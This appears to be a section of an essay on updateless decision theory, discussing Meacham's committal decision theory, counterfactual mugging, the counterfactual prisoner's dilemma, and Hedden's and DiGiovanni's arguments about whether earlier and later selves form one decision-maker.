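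### Committal decision theory

Meacham proposed a theory that goes back to the beginning. It is part of his reply to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's defence of standard decision theory. He agrees that a theory would be blameless if no rule could do better for agents who can't bind themselves, but argues that some rules can. One is *committal decision theory*, which he later renamed cohesive decision theory. It tells an agent to do whatever it would have bound itself to do at the outset, if it had been able to. In the notation used earlier, the agent ranks policies by

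V₀(π) = Σ P₀(w if the agent follows π) × U₀(w)

where P₀ and U₀ are its initial probabilities and utilities. A policy here assigns an act to every combination of beliefs, utilities and options the agent might have. The agent finds the best policy and performs the act that the policy assigns to its present situation. It doesn't need willpower or foresight, and it need not have committed itself to anything earlier. Like other updateless agents, it still uses what it learns to tell which part of the policy applies.

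Meacham supports committal decision theory partly with the Satan's Apple case, from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve, one by one, within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. One more piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she accepts every piece and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she would take, say, the first hundred pieces and stop. The theory lets her stop without binding herself. The case is good evidence that keeping to a plan can be valuable, but Eve learns nothing along the way that changes how good the plan is, so the case tells us little about whether to judge plans by old beliefs or new ones.

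In a footnote, Meacham says the initial probabilities could be the ones the agent actually started with, the ones it ought to have if it had no evidence, or the ones an ideal subject in its situation would start with. He later called the first interpretation arbitrary, since one could equally well choose the agent's last probabilities, and found the second more attractive.

The choice determines where the informational cutoff falls. The table shows what an agent using the evidential version of the theory does in counterfactual mugging once it knows that the coin landed tails, assuming that every prior without evidence about the toss gives heads a probability of one half.

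| Probabilities used | The agent learned of tails after it started | Its programmer wrote the result into its first beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Its present ones (ordinary EDT) | Refuses | Refuses |
| The ones it started with | Pays | Refuses |
| Evidence-free ones | Pays | Pays |
| An ideal subject's initial ones | Pays | Depends on whether the ideal subject starts out knowing the result |

The evidence-free prior stops Dai's regress because there is no evidence left to remove. But someone still has to specify the prior, including which mathematical facts it contains. The prior can also commit the agent to a large, certain loss. Suppose Omega settles a thousand muggings with one coin that landed tails before anyone built the program, and the programmer wrote that result into the program's code. A policy of paying every time is worth $4.95 million under the evidence-free prior, but the program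 will pay $100,000 and receive nothing. Neither it nor any earlier version thought the policy was a good bet.

Meacham also gives a variant for agents that don't know what their initial probabilities were. The agent averages over the possibilities, weighting each by its current probability. It uses its present utilities, whereas the original formula would make an adult act on the preferences of an infant. Suppose a program knows that the coin landed tails but can't tell whether it learned this or its programmer wrote it in. By its initial probabilities, paying was worth $4,950 if it learned the result and −$100 if it didn't. The program pays if it thinks there is more than about a 2% chance that it learned the result.

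None of these choices removes the causal cutoff. In the causal version of the theory, the "if" in the formula holds fixed whatever the agent does not affect by following π. If Omega made its prediction before the agent existed, the agent's policy can't change that prediction. By a prior that gives heads one half, paying then costs $50 on average, so the agent refuses. An evidence-free prior removes the agent's knowledge of what happened before it existed, but gives it no influence over those events. The formula can still count effects on any prediction made during the agent's lifetime, even if the agent never rewrote itself, because it treats the agent as following π from the start.

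Meacham admits that the theory has counterintuitive results. An agent who follows its evidential version takes only one box in transparent Newcomb, even when she can see the million. The theory can also lead an alcoholic to go to a bar she enjoys, although she expects to start drinking there. This happens because the best policy is to go and not drink, and the formula measures how good it would be to follow that policy without accounting for the chance that she won't.

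### Can refusing leave the agent poorer either way?

An agent that chooses updatelessly does what it would have committed to, even if it never made the commitment. Chris Leong, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong, questions why it should matter what would have happened if the agent had made it. Leong thinks this doubt is serious in counterfactual mugging, where the gain goes to another possible self, but not in Newcomb's problem.

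Leong and another LessWrong user, cousin_it, independently came up with a case that seems to answer the doubt, the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*. Omega tosses a coin and tells the agent the result. Whichever way it landed, Omega asks for $100, and then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after the opposite result. The agent's winnings are:

| | Would have paid after the opposite result | Would have refused after the opposite result |
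|---|---|---|
| Pays now | $9,900 | −$100 |
| Refuses now | $10,000 | $0 |

An agent that pays after either result is certain to get $9,900, and one that refuses after either result gets nothing. The payer is better off whichever result occurs, not just in a possibility the agent has ruled out. Leong took this as a counterexample to the principle that an agent should consider only possibilities consistent with what it knows.

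A commenter objected that the agent can pay for its own benefit without giving up that principle. It knows how the coin landed but not what Omega predicted. It would probably reason the same way after either result, so paying now is evidence that it would have paid after the other result. The commenter compared this to a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of an agent in rooms with different colored walls. An EDT agent that accepts this argument will pay, using only its present beliefs. A CDT agent will refuse, because Omega's prediction is already fixed. If Omega revealed the prediction before asking for the money, an EDT agent would refuse too, like one that can see a full box.

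Leong accepted that paying in this case doesn't commit anyone to paying in the original mugging. To weaken the connection between the two responses, he suggested that Omega ask for $200 after tails and $100 after heads, so that an agent could consistently pay one and refuse the other. But even a slight connection is enough. Let k be the amount by which paying now raises the agent's probability that it would have paid after the opposite result. Paying $100 is worthwhile if

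k × $10,000 > $100

or k is above 0.01. For the $200 payment, k has to be above 0.02. It will usually be much higher when the same decision procedure produces both responses.

An agent that gives the connection no weight, as a CDT agent does, ends up worse off if it learns the result too early, however the coin lands. Suppose a CDT agent hears "heads" and can then rewrite itself before Omega makes its prediction. Omega will predict what the agent would have done if it had heard "tails", including any rewriting it would have done then. Nothing the agent installs now affects that, so it refuses to pay and gets nothing. If it had been able to rewrite itself before hearing the result, it would have made itself a payer and collected $9,900. This is a stronger objection to the informational cutoff than the original mugging provides, but it still gives the agent no reason to pay once it has heard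 the result.

The user cousin_it also made an argument about the original mugging. Suppose that before the toss, people can bet on Omega's coin at even odds. Someone who will pay Omega bets $5,050 on tails. If the coin lands heads, she receives $10,000 from Omega and loses the bet, and if it lands tails, she wins the bet and pays Omega $100. Either way she ends up $4,950 ahead. Someone who will refuse to pay can't guarantee a profit with any bet. Whatever bet a refuser makes, a payer can choose one that leaves her $4,950 better off than the refuser on either result, and no refuser can do better than a payer on both results.

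Leong replied that in the original problem nobody tells the agent about the mugging in advance. If someone did, the agent could simply commit to paying. The side bet turns the expected gain from an early commitment into a certain one, but it has the same deadline. Once the agent has learned that the coin landed tails, no bookmaker will offer it even odds. At that point, paying leaves it $100 poorer than refusing, whether or not it placed a bet earlier.

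Both arguments came up in a discussion of whether an agent should care about the selves it would have been. An agent's values could simply include caring about them. If it values a dollar in the heads world at more than one cent in the actual one, it will pay Omega even though it is certain that the coin landed tails. One reader suggested that an agent give some weight to possibilities that are no longer open, but less than it gives to those that still are. An agent with such values doesn't need an old prior. But the arguments don't show that every agent should have these values, and the mugging is a puzzle mainly for agents that care only about what actually happens.

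### Are earlier and later selves one decision-maker?

The opposing view denies that an earlier self has any special authority. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that the beliefs and other attitudes a person ought to have at a given moment don't depend directly on those she has at other moments. Hedden also argues that in forming them, she should treat her own past and future attitudes as she would treat other people's.

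One of Hedden's arguments uses a machine that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and builds exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one of them, both or neither. Hedden argues that we can know what the duplicate in Los Angeles ought to believe without settling this, because it depends only on her present evidence. A program that copies itself or builds a successor raises the same question about identity. If Hedden is right, neither copy has to work out whether it is the program that held Sunday's beliefs.

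People who think a person's beliefs must fit together over time often argue that she will otherwise accept bets that are certain to lose money. Hedden gives an example. A woman thinks a claim E is 50% likely, and that if E is true, another claim H is 75% likely. But if she learns E, she will give H only 65%, which breaks the standard rule for learning. A bookmaker can offer her bets that each look fair at the time, with a cent added to make them attractive:

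| | E and H | E but not H | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets accepted before she learns whether E is true | +$30 | −$70 | −$5 |
| Bet accepted after she learns E | −$35 | +$65 | Not offered |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Hedden replies that this is a prisoner's dilemma between her earlier and later selves. Each prefers to accept its own bets whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both declined. When two different people end up in this position, we don't conclude that either is irrational. The betting argument assumes that the same position does show irrationality when it arises between two selves of one person, which is the point in dispute.

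Hedden's example doesn't work against an agent that refuses to pay Omega, since that agent follows the standard rule for learning. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses a guaranteed loss that can affect an agent whose way of updating has many defenders. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and at the second waking she doesn't remember the first. On Sunday she can accept a bet that wins about $15 on heads and loses about $15 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can accept another that loses about $20 on heads and wins about $5 on tails. If she accepts every bet, she loses about $5 however the coin lands. But if she is an EDT agent who gives tails a probability of 2/3 on waking, each bet looks slightly favorable when it is offered.

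DiGiovanni says that if Beauty can commit on Sunday, she should commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, she should accept the second bet when she wakes, because her evidence then favors it. He compares this with the view that an agent should commit to paying Omega if it can, but shouldn't pay if it is "born into" the problem.

In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni also asks why people expect to carry out intentions that no longer benefit them. He thinks that usually either they have learned nothing relevant since forming the intention, or the intention has already settled what they will do. In other everyday cases, the later self has its own reason to follow through. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym, for example, will find exercising less unpleasant. By contrast, DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine psyching himself up so much that he would feel worse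 about taking both boxes when he could see the million. He worries that some people are making "fake commitments", in which they act against their present interests without having secured the benefits of a real commitment, because they could have decided otherwise.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, however, points out that the hitchhiker in the desert would gladly set up a bomb to blow off her arm if she didn't pay in the city, and asks why she shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. In response, DiGiovanni asks us to imagine that the hitchhiker's mother, who values her daughter's life as much as the hitchhiker does, finds her safe in the city, and the harmless driver demands that the mother burn $5. The mother has no reason to do it, even though she is very glad that he rescued her daughter. Carlsmith can reply that the driver's prediction was about the hitchhiker, so her choice is connected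 with her rescue in a way that her mother's isn't. But once the hitchhiker knows she is safe, that connection matters to her only if she still gives weight to the possibility that she isn't.

Some positions lie in between. In *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, Easwaran and Stern agree that people are under no general pressure to make their beliefs cohere over time, but argue that they are in particular cases. A defender of paying would then need to show that counterfactual mugging is one of them. Podgorski has argued that extended mental processes, such as reasoning, have standards of their own. Such standards might require an agent that hears "tails" halfway through designing a successor to finish the design using the beliefs it started with. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016), Hedden replies that any such standards would have to derive from standards for single moments,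 so they couldn't give the old beliefs independent authority.

Hedden's claims count against letting a fifteen-year-old's prior decide, or an agent's own initial probabilities, but they don't clearly count against an evidence-free prior. Hedden himself thinks that there is exactly one rational prior, and that a person's beliefs should always be that prior conditioned on her present evidence. The prior doesn't belong to any earlier self, so someone could form her beliefs as Hedden recommends and still use the unconditioned prior to choose her policies. (Hedden also allows that rationality may require a set of priors instead of a single one. The agent could then get conflicting advice. If Omega replaced the coin with some disputed fact and the priors gave the winning side anything from 0.1% to 50%, some would recommend paying and others wouldn't, since the threshold is about 1%.)

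A defender of refusing needs a further premise to rule this out, namely that decisions, like beliefs, should depend on present evidence. A defender of paying needs the premise that decisions should be best by some prior that leaves out the news, even if nobody ever decided using that prior. DiGiovanni says he can't call people wrong if they accept this second premise as a basic principle. But he rejects the argument that one-boxing in transparent Newcomb is the most profitable policy even from the standpoint of an agent that can see the million. He replies that this is true only by a prior that leaves the boxes' contents uncertain, so the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. The same reply would apply to the claim that paying Omega is the most profitable policy. Meacham makes the same complaint about the other side, arguing that anyone who asks why an agent should do what seems reasonable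 by its initial probabilities is assuming that its present ones set the standard. He would choose between theories by how well their recommendations match our intuitions about cases. That may help with Eve and the apple, but intuitions about counterfactual mugging are divided, and they shift when the story suggests that Omega will come back.
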